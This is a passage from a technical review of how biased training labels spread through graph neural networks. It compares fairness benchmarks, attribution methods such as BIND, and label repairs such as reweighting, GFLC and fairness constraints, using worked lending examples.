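The gains in accuracy are weak evidence about real clients, because the researchers used the labels, including those of test clients, to decide which edges to change. The edited graphs are still useful as simulations of how bias might spread if creditworthy people really did tend to be linked to each other. But the level of label homophily that an evaluator builds in also affects how easily correct neighbours outweigh planted errors, so she should test several levels.

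### Graphs with adjustable bias

Qian and colleagues also provide a generator for fully synthetic graphs, which gives the evaluator more control. It works in three steps:

1. Assign each node a group and a label, using a chosen share for each of the four combinations.
2. Draw the node's features from two bell curves, one that depends on the label and one that depends on the group. More variance makes the label or the group harder to infer.
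3. Add edges at random, with a separate probability for each of the ten possible pairings of the four combinations.

Syn-1, for example, has 5,000 nodes split roughly equally among the four combinations of group and label. Edges are most common among negative nodes in the first group and among positive nodes in the second. The GCN correctly classified 95% and 92% of these nodes, respectively, but only 79% of negative nodes in the second group. Although the labels were correct and the GCN's overall accuracy was eight points higher than the MLP's, its parity gap was 11.0 points, compared with 1.8 for the MLP.

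The generator has no setting for label bias, but an evaluator can add it. She should generate the edges from the original labels and then flip some of the labels. If she flipped them first, the wrongly refused women would get edges to people who were rightly refused, and the test would mix the effect of label bias with the effect of different edges.

Sport is one of two further graphs from Twitter. The task is to predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, and the groups are Black and white players. Because 92% of one group and 7% of the other have the positive label, a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 86 points. The GCN's gap was 81 points, compared with 30 for the MLP. Qian and colleagues present this as a loss of fairness, but the GCN's gap was larger because it was more accurate, at 95% compared with 67%. Its equal opportunity gap was smaller, at 3.5 points compared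 with 9.0. The recorded sport also doesn't depend on anyone's prejudice, so Sport is a poor choice for studying label bias.

### The same model in five evaluations

Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, tested eight methods with four GNN architectures and three rules for when to stop training, or 96 combinations in all. With that benchmark included, five sets of results are available for a plain GCN on Credit:

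| Evaluation | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant and Castillo | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sasaki | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Qian and colleagues | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Dong and colleagues | 20.6 | 19.2 |

The largest parity gap is eight times the smallest. Different edges may explain part of this difference but not all of it, since Merchant and Castillo's graph is the same size as Qian and colleagues'. Merchant and Castillo made their own random splits, which preserved the share of each label, and reported each model's scores after a fixed number of training rounds. Many earlier studies had reported scores from the round that did best on the validation data. Merchant and Castillo name their choices of splits and reporting round as a key reason their scores differ from those in the original papers.

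Sasaki estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation in results. On Credit and Bail, the stopping rule accounted for 38% of the variation in the parity gap but only 2% of the variation in accuracy, so an evaluator who watched only accuracy could easily miss the effect. The rule accounted for 15% of the variation in the gap on Pokec and 47% on three new graphs of people from the online databases YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata.

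Small test sets make such effects hard to measure reliably. Qian and colleagues compared stopping rules for NIFTY, a fairness method, on the German dataset. Choosing the training round with the lowest validation loss gave a parity gap of 8.2 points, while a rule that also considers fairness gave 2.6. In a second set of results for the same comparison, the lowest-loss rule had the smaller gap, at 1.1 points versus 1.7.

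### What the comparative benchmarks found

Merchant and Castillo found no fairness method that worked best everywhere. One of their own methods, which changes only the features, cut the GCN's parity gap on Credit from 2.5 points to 0.3 and slightly improved its AUC. On Pokec-z, where the gap was only half a point, the same method reduced it by a third of a point but lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.62. Deleting the sensitive attribute reduced the GCN's gap on German from 5.2 points to 2.9 but increased it on Credit from 2.5 to 6.2.

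Dong and colleagues compared ten methods on seven graphs. Seven of the methods aim at fairness between groups, and which of those did best depended on the measure and the graph. Their baselines were a plain GNN and DeepWalk, which uses only edges. They didn't include a features-only model, so we can't tell from their results how much of any gap comes from the graph.

Sasaki's three new graphs are much larger than the usual ones, with up to 1.1 million people, and the task is to predict each person's occupation. On Wikidata, some combinations ran out of time or memory. Across those that produced results, the correlation between AUC and the parity gap was 0.87. This isn't necessarily evidence of a harsh trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because 77% of the men and 21% of the women with a recorded label are politicians, so a model that predicts better will tend to have a larger gap. On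 YAGO, the labels differ by only two points between people from Western and other countries, but the plain GCN's predictions differed by 24. The labels can't account for a gap that large, so the graph would be worth a closer look.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tests 12 methods, including recent graph foundation models, which learn from many graphs before someone adapts them to a task. Its main fairness measure compares accuracy for the fifth of nodes with the most neighbours and the fifth with the fewest. One foundation model, GFT, was 14.6 points more accurate for the well-connected nodes on a graph of Wikipedia articles, but only 3.6 points more accurate for them on a graph of photography products. A different method had the smallest gap on each of the four graphs the paper highlights. These gaps are between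 nodes with many neighbours and nodes with few, so they can't stand in for gaps between women and men.

None of the four benchmarks is designed to score predictions against labels less biased than the training labels, so if a dataset's labels were biased, a method could rank well by reproducing the bias.

### Zero gaps from useless classifiers

A classifier that approves everyone has no gap on either measure, and one that comes close to approving everyone can't have a large parity gap:

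parity gap ≤ share of all people refused ÷ smaller group's share of the population

If the two groups are equal in size and the model refuses 1% of people, the groups' refusal rates differ by at most two percentage points, even if every refusal is unfair.

Ye and colleagues found this pattern in several fairness methods on Credit. In that graph a positive label means no default, so a false positive is a defaulter whom the model expects to pay. (They describe one method as classifying nearly everyone as a defaulter, but it does the reverse.) The last column is calculated for 1,000 clients, of whom about 221 default:

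| Method | Accuracy | AUC | False positive rate | Parity gap | Defaulters identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 75.7% | 0.74 | 46% | 14.6 | 119 |
| FairGSE | 75.1% | 0.75 | 41% | 5.1 | 129 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0% | 0.62 | 78% | 1.6 | 48 |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 0.64 | 85% | 0.7 | 34 |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 0.72 | 99.8% | 0.5 | fewer than 1 |

FairSIN has the smallest gap and nearly the highest accuracy, but it approves almost everybody, so its accuracy equals the share of clients who don't default. FairGSE, the method Ye and colleagues propose, adjusts edge weights to balance the information that nodes receive from each group. It reduces the GCN's gap by about two thirds and identifies slightly more defaulters.

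The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so it doesn't reveal that FairSIN has a useful ranking but a misplaced cut-off. Qian and colleagues' results include an even clearer case, in which the fairness method FairGNN, under one stopping rule, had an AUC of 0.80 on NBA while giving every player the negative label. Its gaps were exactly zero because all the labels were the same.

Other classifiers have a small gap because they are close to guessing. On German, three of the methods in Dong and colleagues' comparison had parity gaps below half a point:

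| Method | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EDITS | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| NIFTY | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| CrossWalk | 0.4 | 0.51 |

All three methods narrowed the gap but had a lower AUC than the plain GNN's 0.67, and CrossWalk was the only one that ranked people little better than chance. It uses edges and ignores features, and in Qian and colleagues' version of German the edges carry almost no information about credit risk. Dong and colleagues recommend CrossWalk and a similar method, FairWalk, to users who care more about small gaps than about accuracy, but on German that advice would lead a lender to a model that barely separates good risks from bad ones.

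Balanced accuracy exposes both kinds of failure. It is the average of two shares, the positive people whom the model approves and the negative people whom it refuses. Here are three invented classifiers, for a population in which 78% of people are positive:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same score and approves them | 78% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
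| Approves half of the people at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ranks people well but approves them all | 78% | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |

These failures can also hide the spread of biased labels. If the models trained on each set of labels both approve everyone, the transferred gap is zero, even if the biased labels have pushed women to the bottom of the ranking. The evaluator can check for this by choosing cut-offs so that both models approve the same share of people overall, such as 50%, and comparing the gaps again.

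### A checklist for the test graph

A graph is suitable for a test of how label bias spreads if the evaluator can answer yes to these questions:

- Do some nodes have both a biased label and a better one? If not, are the existing labels good enough to serve as the reference after she plants a bias?
- Does she know how the edges came about, and would the same information be available for people without a label?
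- Are label homophily and sensitive homophily both clearly above the level expected by chance? A graph that fails on sensitive homophily, such as Bail, can still serve as a control.
- With reference labels, does a GNN predict better than an MLP? If not, the test may still reveal a risk, but few people would have reason to use a GNN on that graph.
- Does the test set contain enough people with a positive reference label in each group? NBA does not.
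- Has she recorded the version of the graph, the coding of the labels, the split and the stopping rule?

No standard graph meets every criterion. Testing on both Credit and one of the Pokec graphs would cover a financial outcome and a real social network. A synthetic graph would let the evaluator vary homophily while keeping everything else the same.

At a minimum, she needs four baselines:

- **One answer for everyone**, which shows how much accuracy and how small a gap a useless classifier can achieve.
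- **An MLP**, which shows how much bias spreads through the features alone.
- **Label propagation**, which shows what the edges can do without features.
- **A plain GCN**, which shows whether a more complex graph model or a fairness method improves on the simplest one.

The last three need to be trained separately on the reference labels and the biased labels, with the same split and stopping rule. For each model, the evaluator should report the approval rate in each group, the signed gaps, the balanced accuracy and the AUC, using the reference labels for any measure that needs labels.

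## Finding the labels responsible and testing a repair

An evaluator who has found a transferred gap will want to know which of the lender's 400 labels caused it. The direct method is to delete one labelled client, retrain the model, measure the gap again, and repeat this for the other 399. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that such retraining usually takes too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the effect of each deletion from the model already trained. *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts them to group gaps in GNNs with a method called BIND.

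### The effect of one labelled client

The parity gap is too coarse for this purpose, because deleting one client rarely changes anybody's decision. BIND instead compares the groups' scores using the Wasserstein distance. For two groups of equal size, this is calculated by pairing their scores in order from lowest to highest and averaging the absolute differences. If three women score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 and three men score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the distance is 0.133. Lowering the second woman's score to 0.37 raises the distance to 0.143, while the parity gap at a cut-off of 0.5 stays the same. The distance is never negative, so an evaluator also needs the average scores to see which group scores higher.

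With m labelled clients, BIND estimates the effect of deleting client i in two steps:

change in weights ≈ (1/m) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of client i's loss + gradient of the neighbour term)

change in distance ≈ gradient of the distance · change in weights

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Where the loss is nearly flat, one client can move the weights a long way. (The signs in the paper's formulas are inconsistent, so anyone implementing them should check a few nodes by retraining.)

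In a model with a single weight, the approximation is accurate for deleting one label but much too small for a large batch. The model predicts one approval rate for the lender's 100 creditworthy women, of whom officers approved 60. The estimated effect of deleting one refusal is 0.6/100, or 0.0060, and retraining gives 60/99 − 0.6, or 0.0061. Adding up the estimates for all 40 wrong refusals gives 0.24, but retraining without them raises the rate by 0.40.

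Deleting a client from the graph also removes her features from her neighbours' averages, which changes the loss of any labelled client nearby. The neighbour term in BIND adds up those changes. BIND's estimates got worse when Dong and colleagues left the term out.

BIND ignores a similar effect on unlabelled clients, whose predictions also lose her features, and justifies this with an upper limit on how much their representations can change. If a single path joins two clients and everyone on it has ten neighbours, the limit is 10% when the clients are one edge apart and 1% when they are two edges apart. With three neighbours each, the limits are 33% and 11%, so the approximation is less safe in a sparse graph.

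Dong and colleagues tested BIND on a one-layer GCN with four graphs: Recidivism, small versions of the two Pokec graphs, and Income, which links similar people from the Adult census data. BIND was more than 450 times faster than retraining, and its estimates correlated with the retrained results at above 0.9. Most single nodes had tiny effects, so this comparison used sets of nodes with large estimated effects. It also used only nodes whose neighbourhoods did not overlap. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that BIND is accurate for a cluster of linked labels, such as those from the unfair office.

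### Influential labels and wrong labels

Deleting the nodes that BIND ranked as most harmful did narrow the gaps. These are the results for a plain GCN and after deleting 10% of the training nodes, averaged over three runs:

| Graph | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25.9 → 14.7 | 32.3 → 16.2 | 74.7% → 71.7% |
| Recidivism | 7.5 → 6.6 | 5.2 → 4.2 | 89.8% → 88.5% |
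| Pokec-z | 7.3 → 1.0 | 7.6 → 2.3 | 63.2% → 62.9% |
| Pokec-n | 6.6 → 2.5 | 2.3 → 2.2 | 58.5% → 58.8% |

This doesn't show that the deleted nodes had wrong labels, since correct labels can also contribute to a gap. The lender's files list 140 of the 200 women as refused, 40 of them wrongly. In a model that knows only a client's sex, deleting any one of the 140 raises the women's approval rate by the same amount, from 60/200 to 60/199, so ranking nodes by influence cannot separate the 40 wrong refusals from the 100 correct ones. Better features would help, but a correctly refused woman whose features resemble those of many other women could still rank near the top. Wrongly refused men would rank near the bottom, because deleting them would widen the gap.

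Deleting a client is also a different change from correcting her label. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) points out that earlier work on influence and fairness considered only removing or reweighting training examples. In a GCN, labels enter only through the loss, so a correction leaves the neighbours' inputs alone and the estimate becomes simpler:

change in weights ≈ (1/m) × H⁻¹ × (gradient with the recorded label − gradient with the corrected label)

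In the one-weight model, this gives 0.01 for each corrected refusal and 0.40 for all 40, exactly what retraining would give. It estimates the effect of correcting a label but provides no evidence that the label is wrong.

The lender can rank files by influence to decide which ones its panel should re-examine first. An evaluator can test this ranking by planting bias. If she alters 40 of 400 labels and 12 of them appear in the top 40, that is three times the number expected by chance. She should compare this result with that of a simpler ranking, such as one based on how confidently a model predicts a different label from the one recorded.

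### Reweighting the recorded labels

Some repairs need no list of wrong labels. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum assume that the person assigning labels tries to be accurate but is biased. Among all the ways of labelling with a given amount of bias, the biased labels are the ones closest to the truth. ("Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.) When the bias concerns approval rates, it follows that

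recorded odds of approval = true odds × a constant for the group

Giving approved and refused women different weights in the loss can cancel such a constant. The algorithm looks for the right weights by trial:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's predicted approval rate with the overall rate.
3. If a group's rate is too low, give more weight to its approved members and less to its refused ones.
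4. Retrain and repeat.

The method leaves every label unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider an advantage because courts might regard altered labels as falsified data. It also suits a GCN, where it only requires multiplying each client's loss by a number.

The lender's officers don't fit the model exactly. They refused 40% of creditworthy women whatever their other features, which multiplies the probability of approval by 0.6 instead of multiplying the odds by a constant. With weights of 0.7 for approved women and 0.3 for refused ones, the odds rise by a factor of 2.33:

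| Chance that the panel would approve her | Chance in the files | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 59% | 77% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 6% | 13% |

The reweighted probabilities are wrong for strong and weak applicants, but every decision is correct with a cut-off of 0.5 because 2.33 is the right factor at that point. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the approval rates match, so it will find this factor only if the same proportion of men and women deserve approval. Jiang and Nachum state this condition as an assumption that the true labels already satisfy the fairness criterion.

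A single factor for all women also fails if the bias comes from one office. Creditworthy women near the unfair office have a recorded approval rate of 20%, so the lender needs a factor above 4 to approve them. With that factor, the lender would also approve a woman near a fair office who has only a 25% chance of deserving approval.

Jiang and Nachum scored most of their experiments against the recorded labels. The exception was a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which they changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and measured accuracy against the correct labels. Accuracy was 97.9% after training on the true labels, 88.2% after training on the altered ones and 96.2% with reweighting, which recovered more than four fifths of the loss. But they gave the method the correct target by setting it to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true share. A lender with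 biased records would have to guess the equivalent figure.

### Correcting labels with a graph

Sulaiman and Roy's GFLC changes the labels themselves. Using its graph of similar applicants, it gives every label a score:

score = 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.6 × disagreement with neighbours + 0.2 × gain in parity

The first term is high when a preliminary classifier has low confidence in its prediction for the applicant. The second adds up the weights of the applicant's edges to neighbours with the opposite label. The third is the improvement in parity from flipping the applicant's label. GFLC then flips the labels with the highest scores.

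Before computing disagreement, GFLC adjusts each edge's weight by its curvature, which compares the edge with those it meets at either end. The formula weakens edges that are heavier than those around them, although Sulaiman and Roy say it strengthens them. If every node has ten neighbours, an edge 1.5 times as heavy as those around it drops almost to zero in the first round, while an edge of average weight keeps a fifth of its weight. Sulaiman and Roy report no results without the adjustment, so its contribution is unknown.

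They compared GFLC with Fair-OBNC, an earlier correction method, on the bank account data with errors planted among older applicants:

| Labels flipped among older applicants | AUC, GFLC | AUC, Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

GFLC also kept the two age groups' rates of predicted fraud nearly equal at every cut-off, whereas with Fair-OBNC the rates moved far apart at high cut-offs. The comparison gives GFLC an advantage, because its figures come from one chosen configuration, while those for Fair-OBNC are averages over 50 random ones. The study didn't train a model on the uncorrected labels, so it can't show that either method is better than leaving the labels uncorrected.

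The rule for how many labels to flip is also flawed because it moves each group's recorded fraud rate to within 5% of the overall recorded rate, which the planted errors have inflated. Suppose a fifth of applicants are 50 or over. Planting errors in 20% of their labels raises the overall recorded rate from about 1% to about 5%. The rule then relabels nearly 4% of younger applicants from legitimate to fraudulent, although all of their labels were correct. Parity improves partly because the method spreads the errors to the other group.

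### When the neighbours are biased too

GFLC treats disagreement with neighbours as a sign of error. As with message passing, the result depends on whose labels the neighbours have. Here are the expected numbers for two creditworthy women, one wrongly refused and one correctly approved, if each has ten creditworthy neighbours:

| Where the neighbours come from | Neighbours who disagree with the wrong refusal | Neighbours who disagree with the correct approval |
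|---|---|---|
| All creditworthy applicants | 8 | 2 |
| Creditworthy women at any office | 6 | 4 |
| Creditworthy women at the unfair office | 2 | 8 |

In the last row, the correct label looks wrong because it disagrees with the neighbours' labels. A method that flips the labels that disagree most would therefore change approvals to refusals for the few women whom the unfair office treated properly. GFLC's parity rule gives some protection because it calls for changing refusals to approvals in a group with a low approval rate. But the wrongly refused women would be among the last it chose, after correctly refused women with many approved neighbours.

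If the lender knows which office made each decision, it can avoid this by comparing each woman only with similar applicants at other offices. Those offices refused no creditworthy women, so the labels of all ten neighbours would contradict a wrong refusal and match a correct approval. Without that information, more rounds of correction would only make the cluster more uniform.

An evaluator can test a correction method by adding scattered label errors in one test and clustered errors in another. For each test, she should report what share of the labels the method changed had been wrong, and what share of the wrong labels it restored.

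### Constraining the predictions

Another kind of repair leaves the labels alone and requires the model's predictions to satisfy a fairness criterion. If the criterion depends on labels, biased labels can distort it. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) worked out which criteria are robust to this bias for a firm that approves everyone above a cut-off, with a separate cut-off for each group.

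Take a rule that approves 80 of 100 creditworthy people and 20 of 100 others, among women and men alike. The middle column shows how the rule appears for women if officers wrongly refused 40 creditworthy women at random. The last column shows how it appears for men if officers instead wrongly approved 40 men who were not creditworthy:

| Measure | True value, both groups | Women, after 40 wrong refusals | Men, after 40 wrong approvals |
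|---|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone approved | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of creditworthy people approved | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Share of others approved | 20% | 37% | 20% |

The 60 creditworthy women who keep their correct labels are a random sample of all creditworthy women, so the rule still approves 80% of them. But the recorded refusals now include 40 creditworthy women, 32 of whom the rule approves, so it seems to approve too many bad risks among women (52 out of 140). A lender that enforced equal false positive rates would respond by refusing more women. If the label errors are instead wrong approvals of men, enforcing equal opportunity would mislead the lender into loosening its standard for men, who are already treated equally.

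Statistical parity is robust to both errors because it doesn't use labels. Liao and Naghizadeh confirmed the pattern by adding errors to real data. When they flipped the labels of unqualified men in the Adult dataset, each additional 10% flipped widened the equal opportunity gap by about 5 points under an equal opportunity constraint, but barely changed the parity gap under a parity constraint.

A fairness criterion can still hold when labels are biased and yet leave people worse off. When one group's labels include wrong refusals, parity and equal opportunity keep the groups equal but raise the cut-off for both, so creditworthy men lose loans as well. Lending without a constraint may be worse. On US credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh found that an unconstrained lender would have refused every Black applicant even at fairly low rates of label bias, and that all the constraints they tested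 prevented this.

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic about equal opportunity. They proved that if two groups are identical and one has random label errors in both directions, enforcing equal opportunity on the recorded labels produces a classifier that can't tell positives from negatives in the group with correct labels. In their experiment with 30% of women's labels flipped in the Adult dataset, the constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 points to 1.8 by making the classifier label most people positive. For men, whose labels were all correct, the false positive rate rose from 47% to 84% and accuracy fell from 80% to 73%.

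They also derive a formula for the true gap that seems to contradict Liao and Naghizadeh. Applied to the middle column of the table, it says that the rule approves only 63% of creditworthy women:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 37% = 63%

The formula assumes that the rule treats a wrongly refused woman like anyone else with a recorded refusal. In this example, the rule approves 80% of wrongly refused women because their features show that they are creditworthy. The formula would be more accurate for a model that had learned to copy the officers' decisions.

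Neither result holds when the bias is clustered. If a model mostly refuses creditworthy women near the unfair office, the recorded labels make the model look fairer than it is, because few of those women have a recorded approval. An equal opportunity constraint can therefore appear satisfied while the model denies loans to creditworthy women.

Wang and colleagues' remedy corrects both the constraint and the loss, using an error rate for each group. In the lender's files, every approved woman would count as 1.67 approvals minus 0.67 refusals. The 60 approved women then contribute 100 approvals and −40 refusals, which cancels the 40 wrong refusals without identifying them. Here are the results on Adult, with flip rates between 15% and 55% depending on the group and the label. The gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates:

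| Training | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary constraint | 0.5 | 83.8% |
| Altered labels, ordinary constraint | 8.4 | 76.1% |
| Altered labels, correction with known error rates | 1.5 | 81.2% |
| Altered labels, correction with estimated error rates | 1.4 | 76.0% |

With estimated error rates, which are all a lender would normally have, the correction closed most of the gap but recovered none of the accuracy. On the small German dataset, it increased the gap from 2.7 points to 11.8. The second method, group peer loss, had a gap of zero on that dataset when given the true error rates, but its accuracy was 70%, about what a classifier would get by giving everyone the more common label.

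### When parity helps and when it harms

Because parity ignores labels, whether it repairs anything depends on the true rates. Imagine two lenders with identical files, in which 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women have a recorded approval. At the first, 100 women deserved approval and officers wrongly refused 40. At the second, every label is correct. Both lenders now approve the 100 highest-ranked women as well as the 100 highest-ranked men, and in each case the ranking within each group is perfect:

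| Lender | Creditworthy women | Errors when following the files | Errors under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 wrong refusals | 0 |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 40 wrong approvals |

Nothing in the approval rates reveals which lender is which.

The argument for parity is that it can recover correct decisions from biased labels without anyone having to find the errors. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examined when fairness constraints can recover the original best classifier from biased training data. *ABCFair*'s school data fit this argument, since boys and girls passed at nearly the same rate. But the recovery proof for parity in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) requires the true best classifier to satisfy parity already. If it doesn't, the constraint rules that classifier out.

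The same condition applies to graph methods that move the groups' predictions closer together, such as Kariotakis and Konar's FairProp. A lender could defend parity as a policy even if creditworthiness differed between groups, for example because past discrimination had lowered women's incomes. Parity would then be a policy choice about who gets loans, and the lender shouldn't present it as a correction of wrong labels. To tell wrong labels from a real difference in creditworthiness, the lender needs reference labels for a random sample of each group.

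### What a repair has to show

A repair should bring a model trained on biased labels closer to one trained on reference labels, so the comparison needs the ordinary model as its baseline:

remaining transferred gap = gap of the repaired model trained on biased labels − gap of the ordinary model trained on reference labels

Using the repaired model on both sides would give a parity constraint a transferred gap of zero by construction, however many errors it made.

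A small remaining gap isn't sufficient either. In this invented example, half of the clients in each group are creditworthy, and the ordinary model trained on reference labels has no parity gap. Repair A approves refused women at random until the rates match, repair B finds most of the right women, and repair C treats men as badly as women:

| Model | Parity gap | Creditworthy refused, women / men | Others approved, women / men | Accuracy, reference labels |
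|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels, no repair | 0 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 90.0% |
| Biased labels, no repair | 12 | 30% / 10% | 6% / 10% | 86.0% |
| Repair A | 0 | 24% / 10% | 24% / 10% | 82.9% |
| Repair B | 1 | 12% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 89.5% |
| Repair C | 0 | 30% / 30% | 6% / 6% | 82.0% |

Repair B is the only one of the three that improves accuracy on the reference labels, even though it leaves the largest gap. The error rates show that the model still refuses 24% of creditworthy women after repair A, and that repair C only makes it refuse more men.

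The evaluator should also apply the repair to labels without planted errors, since a lender rarely knows how biased its records are. When Wang and colleagues did this with the original Adult labels, their two methods lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and 81.2%, and raised the gap from 0.5 points to 3.5 and 3.8. They attribute the harm to the step that estimates error rates. On arrest records from COMPAS, the gap fell from 4.5 points to 2.9 and 1.9, with a small loss of accuracy. They suggest those labels may have been more biased to begin with, but they can't confirm this from the result because they scored the predictions against the same records.

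Two further tests remove conditions that favour many repairs. The first uses groups whose true rates, measured from the reference labels, differ. A repair based on parity will look better than it should when those rates are equal, as they were after Sulaiman and Roy shuffled the age groups. The second uses clustered errors, which can defeat a repair that relies on neighbours.

In all these tests, the evaluator should choose the repair's settings using biased validation labels, as the lender would have to. The evaluator should use reference labels only to train the baseline and to score the final results. If a repair works only when tuned on reference labels, the lender would do better to add those labels to the training set and compare the result.
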